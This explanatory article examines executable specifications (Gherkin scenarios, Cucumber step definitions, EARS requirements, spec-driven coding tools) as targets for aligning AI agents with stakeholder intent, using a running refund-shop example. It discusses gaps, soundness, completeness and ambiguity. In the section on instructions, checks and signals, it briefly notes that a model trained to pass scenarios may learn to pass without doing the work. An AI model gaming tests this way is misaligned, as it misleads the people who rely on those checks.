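# Executable natural-language specifications as a way to tell AI agents what people want

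## What an executable specification is and how an agent uses it

An executable specification describes how a system should behave, in a form that a program can check against the running system. The best-known kind consists of short, plain sentences, each tied to a piece of code. A shop owner can read the sentences, and a test tool can run the code and report whether the system does what they describe. Software teams have worked this way since the early 2000s, mostly to settle what a customer wanted before programmers built it. More recently, people have begun giving the same kind of document to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor or a payment system, over many steps and with little supervision.

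A system's stakeholders are the people whose wishes it should serve or respect, such as customers, owners, users and regulators. Their intent is everything they want from the system, including wants they have not stated or not yet noticed. Nobody can give an agent this intent directly, so people have to express it in sentences. How much of the intent is preserved depends on the wording, the code behind it and what the agent does with both.

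### A refund scenario and the code behind it

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of refund requests. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders and can send money back through the payment system. The owner might describe one case like this:

```
Feature: Refunds
  Customers can return an item within 30 days of delivery.

  Scenario: Refund inside the return window
    Given an order for 40 euros that arrived 10 days ago
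    When the customer asks for a refund
    Then the card that paid receives 40 euros
    And the customer gets an email about the refund
```

A scenario is one concrete example of wanted behaviour, usually written in Given-When-Then form: a starting state, an event and an expected result. The keywords and layout are part of Gherkin, a structured plain language that people without programming skills can read and that software can split into steps. In *Given When Then*, the programmer and author Martin Fowler (2013) prefers to think of the Given line as a description of the world before the event, but notes that a test tool treats it as a set of commands that create that state. For example, if a scenario starts with a parcel delivered ten days ago, the tool creates an order in a test copy of the shop and backdates the delivery.

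The code that gives each sentence its effect is a step definition. In pseudocode, the refund scenario needs four:

```
step "an order for {amount} euros that arrived {days} days ago":
    order = test_shop.create_order(amount, delivered = today - days)

step "the customer asks for a refund":
    agent.receive("I'd like my money back, please.", order)
    wait until the agent has finished

step "the card that paid receives {amount} euros":
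    if payments.total_refunded_to(order.card) != amount: raise error

step "the customer gets an email about the refund":
    if no email to order.customer contains "refund": raise error
```

*An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (Alcântara Júnior, Costa and Montandon, 2026) describes three connected files: the scenarios, the step definitions and the code of the system under test. In its example, the scenario file opens with the rule that customers cannot withdraw more than their balance, followed by two cases. Alice has 234.56 in her account and successfully withdraws 200.00, while Hamza has 198.76 and the system declines the same request. The same four step definitions work for both customers because names and amounts are parameters. The rule itself has no step definition, so a system that mishandled every balance except Alice's and Hamza's would pass. Similarly,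 the sentence about 30 days in the refund file is for human readers, and the tool tests only a single order on day 10.

Most teams run such files with Cucumber. According to its reference documentation, Cucumber loads all the step definitions and then takes the steps one at a time. For each step, it looks for a definition whose pattern matches the sentence, extracts the values (here 40 and 10) and passes them to the definition's code. If the code finishes without an error, the step passes and turns green. If the code raises an error, the step turns red and Cucumber skips the rest of the scenario. A step with no matching definition is undefined, which also stops the scenario.

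If the refund agent sends back 40 euros but forgets the email, the first three steps pass and the last one fails. If it sends back 35 euros, the third step fails and the email check never runs, so the owner doesn't find out whether the email was sent. Cucumber also ignores whatever a step definition returns, so a step whose code returns "false" without raising an error still passes. A green step therefore means only that its code raised no error. It shows that "the card that paid receives 40 euros" only if the person who wrote the code made it check this correctly, which is hard to do.

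### From customers' tables to Gherkin

The idea of using a customer's examples as tests goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham. Gojko Adzic (2020), a consultant who wrote *Specification by Example*, traces it to Cunningham's work on financial software, where spreadsheets were the natural way to write examples down. Those spreadsheets influenced Fit (Framework for Integrated Test), the first tool for using examples this way. In *Fit*, Shore (2005) explained that customers gave examples in Word or Excel and programmers turned them into automated tests. A Fit table for the refund shop might have columns for the price, the days since delivery and the money returned, with one example in each row. Tables suited calculations better than sequences of events.

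Dan North came to the subject by teaching programmers to write a test before the code it tests. They kept asking what to test and what to call the tests. North recounted in *Better Software* magazine in March 2006 that much of the confusion went away once "behaviour" replaced "test". He also liked test names with "should" in them, because programmers could then ask whether the system really should behave that way. Late in 2004 the business analyst Chris Matts remarked that the new vocabulary sounded just like analysis, and the two applied it to requirements. This led to the Given-When-Then template, for which Adzic also credits the consultant Liz Keogh. North called the wider practice behaviour-driven development (BDD). In BDD, a team agrees on scenarios with stakeholders before building, then runs them as tests.

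North's example was a cash machine, with one scenario for an account in credit and another for an account past its overdraft limit. North mentioned other cases, such as a dispenser with too little cash, but did not write scenarios for them. Each fragment of a scenario had its own piece of code, so programmers could reuse the one for "the card is valid" in any scenario that needed it. Aslak Hellesøy, from the same circle, created Cucumber in 2008, and its format became the dominant one. When Adzic surveyed followers of the technique for the tenth anniversary of the book, 71% of respondents used Given-When-Then as their main format and 9% used tables.

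Several of the people who built these tools thought the files mattered less than the conversations behind them. Hellesøy complained in Cucumber's *The world's most misunderstood collaboration tool* that anyone who took Cucumber for a testing tool was wrong. Its purpose was to support a workshop in which a business analyst, a programmer and a tester work out examples together before anyone writes code. Keogh told a conference that the most important thing in BDD is the conversation (InfoQ, 2014). Adzic quotes Keogh as ranking having conversations above capturing them, and capturing them above automating them. James Shore, who coordinated the Fit project, had tried to write Fit's own specification in Fit. In *Five Ways to Misuse Fit*, Shore (2007) called using Fit for executable specifications "a really bad idea", because comprehensive coverage brought a crippling maintenance burden. Shore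 advised writing just enough examples to improve communication with the customer.

In the refund shop, such a conversation might begin with the owner saying "within 30 days". The tester asks whether the count starts at the order or at the delivery, and the programmer asks what happens if the customer paid with a gift card. The file records the answers, but the people in the room also learn the reasons, which they can later apply to cases the file doesn't cover. An agent that receives only the file doesn't have those reasons.

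The evidence in Adzic's survey does not fit neatly with Keogh's ranking of conversation above automation. Of the 514 respondents, 339 used examples as acceptance criteria, the conditions under which a team counts a feature as finished. Among these, 22% rated their product in the top category, where users almost never meet problems, against 8% of the others. Teams that also automated their examples chose the top category 26% of the time, twice as often as teams that used examples without automating them. These are self-ratings by people who already followed the subject, and Adzic warns that teams which use examples may simply care more about quality. The same may be true of teams that automate. Still, the results do not support keeping the conversation and dropping the automated checks. They also suggest that the conversation often fails to happen, since about a quarter of respondents said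 that their business representatives mostly did not care about the examples.

### Specifications for coding agents

Coding agents now read specifications, and often write them. This change began with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a goal in a sentence or two and accepts the resulting code with little or no review. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* noted in September 2025 that a request such as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves the model to guess at many requirements. The post introduced Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit for spec-driven development, in which an agent generates code from a specification written beforehand.

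Spec Kit divides the work into four phases. First, the developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed specification. The developer then names the technology and the constraints, and the agent produces a technical plan. In the last two phases, the agent breaks the plan into small tasks and carries them out. The developer is supposed to review the result of each phase and look for omissions. In the workshops that Hellesøy described, people wrote the scenarios themselves. A developer using Spec Kit writes less, because the agent drafts the specification from a short description and the developer reviews it.

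Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, compared three tools described as spec-driven development and found the term's definition "still in flux". Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, sorts the practice by how long the specification stays authoritative. In spec-first work, the specification guides the initial code, and the team may then let it lapse. Spec-anchored teams maintain the specification beside the code and run tests to keep the two consistent. Piskala puts Cucumber in this category. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the specification and a machine regenerates the code, an approach that the company Tessl is trying to extend to general software. If the refund shop changes its return window from 30 days to 14, someone edits the code under the first approach, both the code and the specification under the second, and only the specification under the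 third.

Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, keeps a requirements file, a design document and a list of tasks. Its requirements follow a notation much older than the tool. Mavin, Wilkinson, Harwood and colleagues (2009), in *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax*, proposed a handful of sentence patterns, known as EARS, that lightly constrain ordinary English by fixing the order of the clauses. The standard illustrations come from aircraft engine control. Applied to refunds, the patterns look like this:

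| Pattern | Keyword | A refund requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | none | The refund agent shall log every payment. |
| During a state | While | While the payment system is down, the refund agent shall queue requests. |
| After an event | When | When a customer asks for a refund within 30 days of delivery, the refund agent shall return the price to the card that paid. |
| With an optional feature | Where | Where the shop offers store credit, the refund agent shall mention it. |
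| Against unwanted events | If, then | If the card has expired, then the refund agent shall pass the request to a member of staff. |

Kiro's documentation page on these files, *Feature Specs*, gives the event pattern as its template: "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". An EARS sentence resembles a Given-When-Then scenario, but it states a rule for every order rather than describing one order for 40 euros, so no finite list of examples can check it exhaustively.

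Kiro addresses this with property-based testing. The tool derives a general property from the sentence (for any price and any delivery date within 30 days, the card that paid receives the price), then generates hundreds or thousands of random orders to look for one that breaks it. When it finds a violation, it reduces the input to the smallest one that still fails, so a developer might see an order for zero euros instead of a basket with ninety items. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* states that passing is evidence but not proof, that some requirements do not translate into properties, and that a property that is too weak will pass even when the behaviour is wrong. The tests are also optional by default, so a team can use Kiro's requirements as guidance without ever testing the code against them.

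The word "executable" is used in two senses, which causes confusion. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses it for a specification that the tool tests the generated code against, which is close to the meaning in BDD. GitHub calls a specification executable because an agent can turn it into working software, a definition broad enough to include any clear memo. Spec Kit's specification template, reproduced in documentation hosted by Mintlify, contains acceptance scenarios in Given-When-Then form, but they are ordinary prose with no step definitions. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) concludes that Spec Kit's specifications "remain informal and uncheckable". That is a fair description of the documents but a little harsh on the workflow, since GitHub wants every task to be something a developer can test in isolation. An agent may well write good tests from the prose, but the link between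 a sentence and its test then depends on how the agent interprets the sentence.

### Instruction, check and signal

The shop can put the refund scenario into the text that its agent reads before starting work. The scenario then serves as an instruction and runs no code, so its effect depends on how the model interprets the words. A capable model will not conclude that only orders for exactly 40 euros qualify, so one example can guide many cases. But the model may also extend the example in a way the owner dislikes, because the four lines leave open whether an opened item qualifies.

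To check the agent, the shop runs the scenario's step definitions in a test environment before the agent deals with real customers, and again after every change. The result depends on the code in those definitions rather than the scenario's wording. If the code behind "an email about the refund" searches for the word "refund", the shop has checked only for that word, whatever the owner had in mind. A coding agent can also use the results as it works. Hellesøy described programmers who run Cucumber, see which step fails, write a little code and run it again until the feature works, and an agent can do the same.

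Developers can also use scenarios to select among possible behaviours. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a research system in which a model produces several candidate programs, along with tests that some candidates pass and others fail. The developer marks each test as right, wrong or undefined, and the system discards the candidates that conflict with those answers. In one example, the developer wants the elements that two lists share and rejects a test whose expected output contains the number 2 twice, so the system discards every candidate that preserves duplicates. A model's developers apply the same idea in training when they check many of the model's attempts against the scenarios and adjust the model so that passing attempts become more likely.

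In each of these roles, the scenario serves as an alignment target, meaning that people instruct, select or train an agent to satisfy it as a stand-in for their intent. The consequences of a mistake in the scenario depend on the role. A clumsy sentence in an instruction may do little damage if the model can infer what the owner meant. In a check, the same sentence produces a wrong verdict, which a person can still overrule. In training, the model learns from the wrong verdict, and because training rewards passing, it may learn to pass without doing the work the test is meant to check.

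### Sound and complete specifications

A specification can be wrong by refusing too much or by letting too much through. A behaviour here means one complete way the agent could act, covering every order and every message it might receive. Let *A* be the set of behaviours the specification accepts and *W* the set the stakeholders would accept. The specification refuses too much if some behaviours in *W* are not in *A*, and it lets too much through if some behaviours in *A* are not in *W*.

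- The difference *W* \ *A* holds the behaviours that stakeholders would accept and the specification rejects. The specification is sound if this set is empty.
- The difference *A* \ *W* holds the behaviours that the specification accepts and stakeholders would refuse. The specification is complete if this set is empty.

Lahiri uses the words in the same way: a sound specification rejects no valid implementation, and a complete one rejects the incorrect ones.

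The refund scenario is neither sound nor complete. An agent might return the 40 euros and write to the customer, "We have sent the money back to your card." The owner would be content, but the last step fails because the email lacks the word "refund". This behaviour lies in *W* \ *A*, so the specification is unsound. Another agent might pay out on every request, including one for a parcel that arrived two years ago. It would pass because the only order in the test arrived ten days ago. That behaviour lies in *A* \ *W*, so the specification is incomplete.

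The natural fix for an agent that gives refunds too freely is to add a scenario with a two-year-old order and a Then step that checks that no money moves. Hamza's declined withdrawal serves the same purpose in the cash example. It also helps to add steps that check what should stay the same. In the share-trading scenario that Fowler reproduces, the customer sells 20 shares in one company, and the Then part also checks that the customer still holds 150 shares in another. The refund shop could add a step that checks that no other order gets a refund.

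A behaviour has to pass every scenario, so with *n* scenarios the accepted set is the intersection *A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ. Adding a scenario can therefore shrink *A* but never enlarge it. As a result, *A* \ *W* shrinks or stays the same, while *W* \ *A* grows or stays the same. Adding scenarios can make a specification more complete, but it cannot make an unsound one sound. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which a customer reports a faulty kettle on day 45 and the Then step forbids payment. If the owner would want to pay for a faulty kettle, the longer specification rejects an agent that does the right thing, and only loosening or deleting the new scenario will fix this.

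*W* exists only in the stakeholders' heads, so nobody can list its members, and both properties have to be estimated. In one method Lahiri describes, the tester starts with examples whose good outcomes are known. A sound specification must accept all of them. The tester then alters the outcomes and measures completeness as the share of altered versions that the specification rejects. The step definitions above correctly reject a payment of 400 euros instead of 40. But they accept a payment of 40 euros to the right card and another 40 to a stranger's card, because the code checks only the card that paid.

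People miss gaps like this one even when they look for them. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test of completeness showed that a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The rule that every refund must go to the card used for the purchase has the same gap, because an agent can satisfy it by never refunding anyone. Automated tests of this kind need examples that cover enough cases and altered outcomes that resemble the mistakes people and models really make. Someone who knows what the shop wants still has to say which outcomes are good.

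## What stakeholders leave out of their scenarios

The owner of the refund shop can write scenarios only for the cases that come to mind, and refund requests vary in more ways than a short file can cover. Suppose the right decision depends on five yes/no conditions: whether the parcel arrived within the last 30 days, whether the customer has opened the item, whether it is faulty, whether the customer paid with a gift card, and whether the item was on sale. Five such conditions give 2⁵ = 32 situations. The owner writes six scenarios, each of which fixes the outcome in one situation:

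| | Within 30 days | Opened | Faulty | Gift card | On sale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no | no | refund |
| 2 | no | no | no | no | no | refuse |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | no | refuse |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | refund |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no | refund |
| 6 | yes | no | no | no | yes | refund |

### Counting the policies that fit

The other 26 situations have no scenario, including all 16 in which the customer paid with a gift card. A complete decision table would list an outcome, either "refund" or "refuse", for each of the 32 situations. Since either outcome is possible in each of the 26 situations without a scenario, 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 different tables match all six scenarios. A test tool would pass an agent that followed any of these tables, including one that refused a refund to every gift-card customer with a broken kettle.

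Each further scenario halves the number of possible tables, so the owner would need scenarios for all 32 situations to get down to one table. Adding a condition increases the number by much more. If it also matters whether the person asking is the person who bought the item, there are 64 situations. The six scenarios leave 58 of them open, and about 288 quadrillion tables fit. These counts assume only two outcomes. If the agent can also pass a request to staff, about 2.5 trillion tables fit the six scenarios even with the original five conditions.

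Those six rows allow 67 million possible tables, though few people who read them would realize it. General rules can reduce that number. "Refund anything faulty" settles 16 situations, and "refuse anything else that is late" settles another eight. Together with the scenarios, these two rules leave five situations open, so 32 tables remain possible. But a mistaken rule can give the wrong answer in 16 situations at once, compared with one for a mistaken scenario. For example, "refund anything faulty" could cover a kettle that a customer dropped and then reported as faulty, which the owner may not want. Some wishes, such as a ban on ever doing a certain thing, need a rule because no list of examples can state them.

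Readers also know things that aren't in the file. For example, they know that a shop doesn't refund the same order twice, and that in many countries buyers of faulty goods have some legal rights whatever the shop's policy is.

A reader's sense of what a natural policy looks like is probably the strongest filter. Rows 1 and 2 differ only in timing and have different outcomes, so timing matters. Comparing row 1 with row 3, and row 3 with row 4, shows in the same way that opening and faults matter. If a reader assumes that nothing else matters, there are only eight combinations of these three conditions, and the table settles five of them. The other three leave 2³ = 8 possible tables, and most people would pick the same one without noticing that they had made a choice.

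A capable model that reads the scenarios as instructions will probably make much the same guess. It will then also treat a gift card like any other payment. If the owner wants gift-card customers to get store credit and never money, this natural reading is wrong in 10 of the 32 situations, and the agent has no way to learn that from the file.

### Assumptions about the world

Even a table with all 32 rows filled in correctly could fail the shop's customers, because its conditions refer to facts that the agent cannot observe. For example, the agent has only the delivery date in the order record, which comes from a courier's scanner and may differ from the date the parcel reached the customer.

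Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the classic account of this gap in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave summarises the paper as saying that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". A requirement in their sense describes how the world should be once the system is running. A specification describes only what the system does at its boundary with the world, through the events and states that the two share. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) uses a lift as an example. The customer wants the lift car to come when someone presses a button, but the software can only switch a motor and read sensors in the shaft. Facts about lifts connect what the customer wants to what the software can do, for example that the car rises when the motor runs with its polarity set to "up".

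The account fits into one line:

D, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, S the specification and D the domain knowledge, meaning whatever people know or assume about the relevant part of the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from D and S together. For refunds, the parts might be:

- **R**: A customer who returns an item within 30 days of getting it receives the price back.
- **S**: When the order record shows a delivery date within the last 30 days, the agent instructs the payment system to return the price.
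- **D**: The date in the record is the day the customer got the parcel, and money that the payment system sends reaches the customer.

S alone does not give R, because S guarantees only an instruction to a payment system, while the customer wants money. Jackson requires that R follow from D and S without any further knowledge of the world. In *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) remind students that D and S must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

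Sometimes no specification can give stakeholders what they want. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to state, but an ordinary lift cannot detect who pressed which button, so the building would need different equipment. A shop owner who wants refunds to go only to honest customers has the same problem.

Jackson's best-known illustration concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing and would be catastrophic in the air. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, set it out in four statements:

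- **R**: The pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **S**: The system allows reverse thrust if and only if it detects pulses from the wheel sensors.
- **D1**: The aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning.
- **D2**: The sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.

R follows if the system allows reverse thrust exactly when there are pulses, pulses occur exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. But on a wet runway, the tyres can slide on a film of water without turning. The sensors then send no pulses while the aircraft is moving on the runway, and the system blocks reverse thrust just when the pilot needs it. The software satisfies S, but R fails because D1 is false.

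The example comes from the accident of Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993 and ran off the end of the runway. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) records that two people died. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, the inquiry showed that the braking software "had operated according to its specification". In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about the wheels. The four statements are a simplified model for teaching, not the findings of the inquiry.

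The same paper gives a more ordinary example of such an assumption. An automatic handbrake should release when the driver wants to leave. The controller cannot detect this directly, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when someone presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, and the brake releases even though the driver does not want to leave.

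Van Lamsweerde recommends looking for these cases systematically. The analyst supposes that each assumption in turn is false and works backwards to the conditions that could make it false. Domain experts then judge how likely and how serious each condition is. In the refund shop, the analyst would suppose that the recorded delivery date is not the day the customer got the parcel. The courier may have scanned the parcel at the depot, or a neighbour may have kept it for a week. The owner can then decide whether such cases are common enough to need a scenario. Godfrey and colleagues likewise say that traffic lights need a plan for power cuts only where power cuts are frequent enough to matter.

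Executable scenarios make false assumptions easy to miss. The test shop contains no parcel, so its backdated order record cannot be wrong about where the parcel was. The code behind the Given line makes assumption D true every time the scenario runs, so a passing result is no evidence that D holds outside the test.

An AI agent may also fail to follow the specification, S. Godfrey and colleagues note that people can establish only by observation, and with some probability, that a system built by machine learning behaves as S describes. The owner of the refund shop therefore relies on both the assumptions being true and the agent following S, and either may fail without the other.

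### How often firms complain of missing requirements

In the largest survey on the question, practitioners rated missing requirements as their most common serious problem. The survey is part of NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering), a series that Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner began in 2012 because the field had little evidence about everyday practice. For the 2014/15 round, researchers in ten countries invited companies to take part, normally with one respondent each. Of the 354 organisations that agreed, 228 completed the questionnaire. Respondents picked the five most critical problems in their own experience from a list of 21, and described the causes and effects in their own words.

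In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues report these as the four most frequent answers:

| Problem | Firms naming it | Of these, firms calling it a major cause of project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Moving targets | 76 (33%) | 39 |
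| Requirements too abstract, open to various interpretations | 76 (33%) | 28 |

Firms mentioned incomplete requirements more often than any other problem, but those that named moving targets were more likely to blame them for a failed project (51%, against 39% for incomplete requirements). Whether a firm complains of incomplete requirements does not seem to depend on how it works. The complaint came from 17 of the 39 large firms that used agile methods, in which teams build in short cycles and adjust to feedback, and from 14 of the 30 large firms that planned everything in advance. Among small agile firms, the share was 60%. Researchers who studied a failed project also counted more missing requirements than ambiguous ones.

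The respondents did not agree on why requirements go missing. Of the 91 reported causes, about a third concerned the input to the work, such as stakeholders without a clear view of their own business. Another third concerned methods, such as poor interview techniques or the lack of any check for completeness, and 29% concerned people. The two most common causes were weak qualifications and lack of experience in the team that collected the requirements, but each made up only about 9% of the total.

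The results differ in Brazil, which supplied 74 of the 228 firms. Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data*, built a statistical model from the Brazilian answers. In the model, when a firm had incomplete requirements, the chance of a cause related to people was 70%, compared with 40% for input and 30% for method. One problem may have several causes, so these figures can add up to more than 100% and are not directly comparable with the international shares. They still suggest that skilled interviewers matter a good deal.

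These findings are all opinion. One person answered for each firm, chose from a ready-made list, and may have found it easier to blame a colleague's inexperience than to reconstruct what went wrong. The 48% also counts firms with a complaint, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical specification leaves out. It misses any wish that nobody noticed, since nobody would have complained about it.

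### Why a wish never reaches the file

"Incomplete or hidden" covers several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The gap in the gift-card case exists only because nobody asked the owner, who would have answered at once. Lack of time is a big reason for such gaps. One NaPiRE respondent wrote, "Customers have no time to explain what they actually need", and another had a customer who skipped meetings. A longer list of questions, or someone with more patience to ask them, would help.

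It would help much less with a wish that the owner prefers to keep quiet. Perhaps the owner hopes that the agent will steer hesitant customers towards store credit, but doesn't want this in a file that employees can read and a regulator might ask for. The agent may then disappoint the owner without breaking the specification, though the omission may be good for the customers.

Stakeholders leave some wishes out of their scenarios because they seem too obvious to mention, just as nobody tells a new employee not to insult the customers. Stakeholders also leave things out because skilled judgement is often hard to put into words. An experienced clerk can sense that something is wrong with a refund claim without being able to list the signs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully state. Asking the clerk for a rule may produce a poor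 one. Scenarios often work better than general requirements here, because the clerk can look at a particular claim and say yes or no. But someone has to choose the claims, and a person without the clerk's knowledge won't know which ones are revealing.

Finally, people may not yet know what they want. After a month of refunds, the owner may come to object strongly to customers who order five sizes of a shoe and send back four. An interview before launch could not have uncovered this objection, because the owner had not yet formed it. In the NaPiRE survey, 20 of the 228 firms named customers not knowing what they want as a cause of their problems, and it was one of the main explanations for moving targets (goals or requirements that change). The usual remedy is to show people a working version early and let them react to it.

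### Models that look for missing requirements

A model can ask the owner as many questions as the owner will tolerate, so it should be good at uncovering wishes the owner leaves out. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 101 website descriptions. For each site, annotators wrote a full list of requirements and then a short opening request like one a real customer might make, such as asking for a site that can search for stocks and generate reports. The opening requests left out 632 details across all the sites, and the interviewing model had to uncover these implicit requirements.

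A second model played the customer. It had the missing details but revealed one only in reply to a relevant question, and each interview could last up to 20 turns. The researchers replayed 33 real interviews to check whether the simulated customer behaved like a person. It withheld information in 13% of the cases where the real person had given it, and gave information in 8% of the cases where the real person had not.

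The best of the seven models recovered 32% of the implicit requirements, or about two out of six on a typical site. Questions about content and how users interact with the site had moderate success, but the models rarely uncovered preferences about visual style. Letting the models reason step by step before each question made the interviews shorter and more efficient, but did not reliably uncover more requirements. Many of the useful questions came late in the conversation, when a busy owner might already have left.

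The test was easy in that the simulated customer knew every answer and had no reason to hide any. It covered only the wishes that nobody had asked about, and the models still missed two thirds of them. But it was also harsh, because a real shop owner would probably volunteer a few things unprompted. Models have improved quickly since early 2026, so newer ones may well score higher. The weakness with style still matters, because owners care about things like the tone of an agent's emails, which questioners forget to ask about.

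A more structured interview may help. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) notes that models in free-form conversation often start with generic questions and do not uncover implicit requirements systematically. It proposes giving the model an organised store of interviewing experience from which to choose its questions.

Another approach is to have a model analyze transcripts of conversations with stakeholders. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, built a system called LENS and tested it on twelve interviews of about an hour each at the security company eSentire. LENS first lists what people explicitly asked for. At its best setting, it found every request the researchers had identified, but 27% of the items it listed were not requests. Across all settings, most of these mistakes came from remarks that someone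 did a task by hand, which LENS misclassified as requests to automate the task. In some cases, an employee had ended a sentence with "right?" to confirm that a process was already automated, and LENS recorded a request to automate it.

LENS then infers needs that nobody stated, using a description of the company's tools. For example, after team leads described in an interview how they assess their analysts, LENS suggested automatic transcription of recorded calls to reduce the two hours a month that each analyst's reviews took. Two experts at the company, who were not among the paper's authors, rated 104 such suggestions and judged, on average, that 75% would save time. They agreed only moderately, with one putting 27% of the suggestions in the top category and the other 57%. Their most common complaint was a lack of technical detail.

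That result is encouraging about the suggestions, but it is weaker evidence of what stakeholders want, because the experts judged only whether a suggestion would save time. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not yet consider whether a suggestion is lawful, ethical or acceptable to the people concerned. A model with access to the refund shop's records might propose that the agent automatically refuse customers who return a lot of goods. This would save time, but the owner might be appalled. The study also did not measure how many unstated needs LENS missed, and it is hard to see how it could have, since there is no list of them to compare against.

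A model that works alone on a specification first has to notice that something is missing. This is harder than spotting a vague word, because no single sentence shows the gap. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a benchmark of models as judges of requirements, notes that researchers look for ambiguity in single requirements but look for missing requirements across whole sets. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), coding agents received either a complete description of a software problem or a summary with details removed, and could choose to ask the user for more. The ideal agent asks when details are missing and otherwise proceeds without asking, because needless questions take up the user's time.

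Models leave gaps in the specifications they write, too. *Think Like an Engineer* (2025) lists a lack of edge cases (72.7%) among the faults in Gherkin scenarios that models generated from users' descriptions. Most of the scenarios did not consider errors or alternative courses of events. An owner who relies on a model to draft the refund file may therefore get scenarios for the ordinary cases but none for the gift card.

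### Leaving room on purpose

Engineers can reasonably reply that a specification should be incomplete. Atlee and colleagues teach that it should leave the design open to give the designer "maximum freedom". Godfrey and colleagues warn that a requirement that mentions the parts of one particular solution rules out all others. The refund shop's owner has no reason to specify how the agent looks up an order, and doing so might prevent the agent from using a better method later.

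The Waterloo slides also illustrate the danger, perhaps unintentionally. A city wants to charge a dollar for entry to its parks. Nobody may enter without paying, and anyone who has paid may enter. The first solution on the slides, before fences and turnstiles, is a fee collector backed by armed guards who are told to shoot anyone who tries to enter without paying. This satisfies every stated requirement, but the students and lecturers already know that the city does not want its visitors shot.

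So stakeholders can safely leave a gap on purpose when they have no preference among the options left open, or when whoever fills the gap shares enough of their values to choose well. An agent may meet the second condition most of the time. The first is less common than it appears. Suppose the shop owner doesn't mind what happens in 10 of the 26 open situations but has a definite wish in the other 16. Then, of the 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 tables that fit the six scenarios, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 are acceptable.

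It also matters whether anyone will notice a bad choice while it is still easy to reverse. A human contractor who finds a gap in the plans can call the client, and usually knows which gaps are worth a call. An agent that handles thousands of requests overnight may fill the same gap in the same wrong way each time. Optimising the agent heavily to score well on the scenarios makes this worse. Theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective can harm the things it leaves out.

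A deliberate gap and an accidental one look identical in the file. The owner can partly fix this with little effort by writing down which gaps are intentional. One sentence can let the agent choose the wording of its emails. Another can tell it to pass any request to a member of staff if the scenarios do not cover the payment method. That second sentence handles all 16 gift-card situations, including any the owner has never imagined, though it takes some staff time. The owner then learns about the gap when the first customer with a gift card makes a request, before the agent has sent any money.

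## How one sentence gets several readings

People can understand the same written scenario differently. Requirements engineers call a sentence ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable reading, even for people who know the context. The dangerous ambiguities are usually the ones nobody notices. *Requirements Engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Berry (2007), describes writers who don't realize their phrase has a second meaning. *TAPHSIR* (2022) describes the same problem among readers. If two people understand a requirement differently and each is confident, neither will raise the difference in a meeting, and it may survive into the finished software.

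### A water tank and four programs

Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, borrow an example from an earlier paper on software for nuclear power plants. A system must shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The requirement is clear enough when the water is calm. If there are waves, the engineer has to decide which number must exceed 100, which could be the mean level over the last four seconds, the median, the minimum or the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level).

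These choices lead to four different programs. The table shows what each program would calculate for three wave patterns, using five invented measurements per pattern, spread over four seconds. A program shuts off the pumps if the number it calculates is above 100.

| Levels in metres | Mean | Median | Root mean square | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 112, 112, 112, 98 | 106.4 | 112 | 106.6 | 98 |
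| 98, 110, 98, 110, 98 | 102.8 | 98 | 103.0 | 98 |
| 85, 115, 99, 115, 85 | 99.8 | 99 | 100.7 | 85 |

The software engineers in the example assumed the minimum and did not notice that they had made a choice. As the first row shows, a program that uses the minimum leaves the pumps on while the water averages more than six metres over the limit, because a single trough below 100 metres prevents the shut-off. With large, fast waves, the level could become dangerous without triggering the shut-off. Kamsties and colleagues add that engineers in many other fields would have assumed the root mean square.

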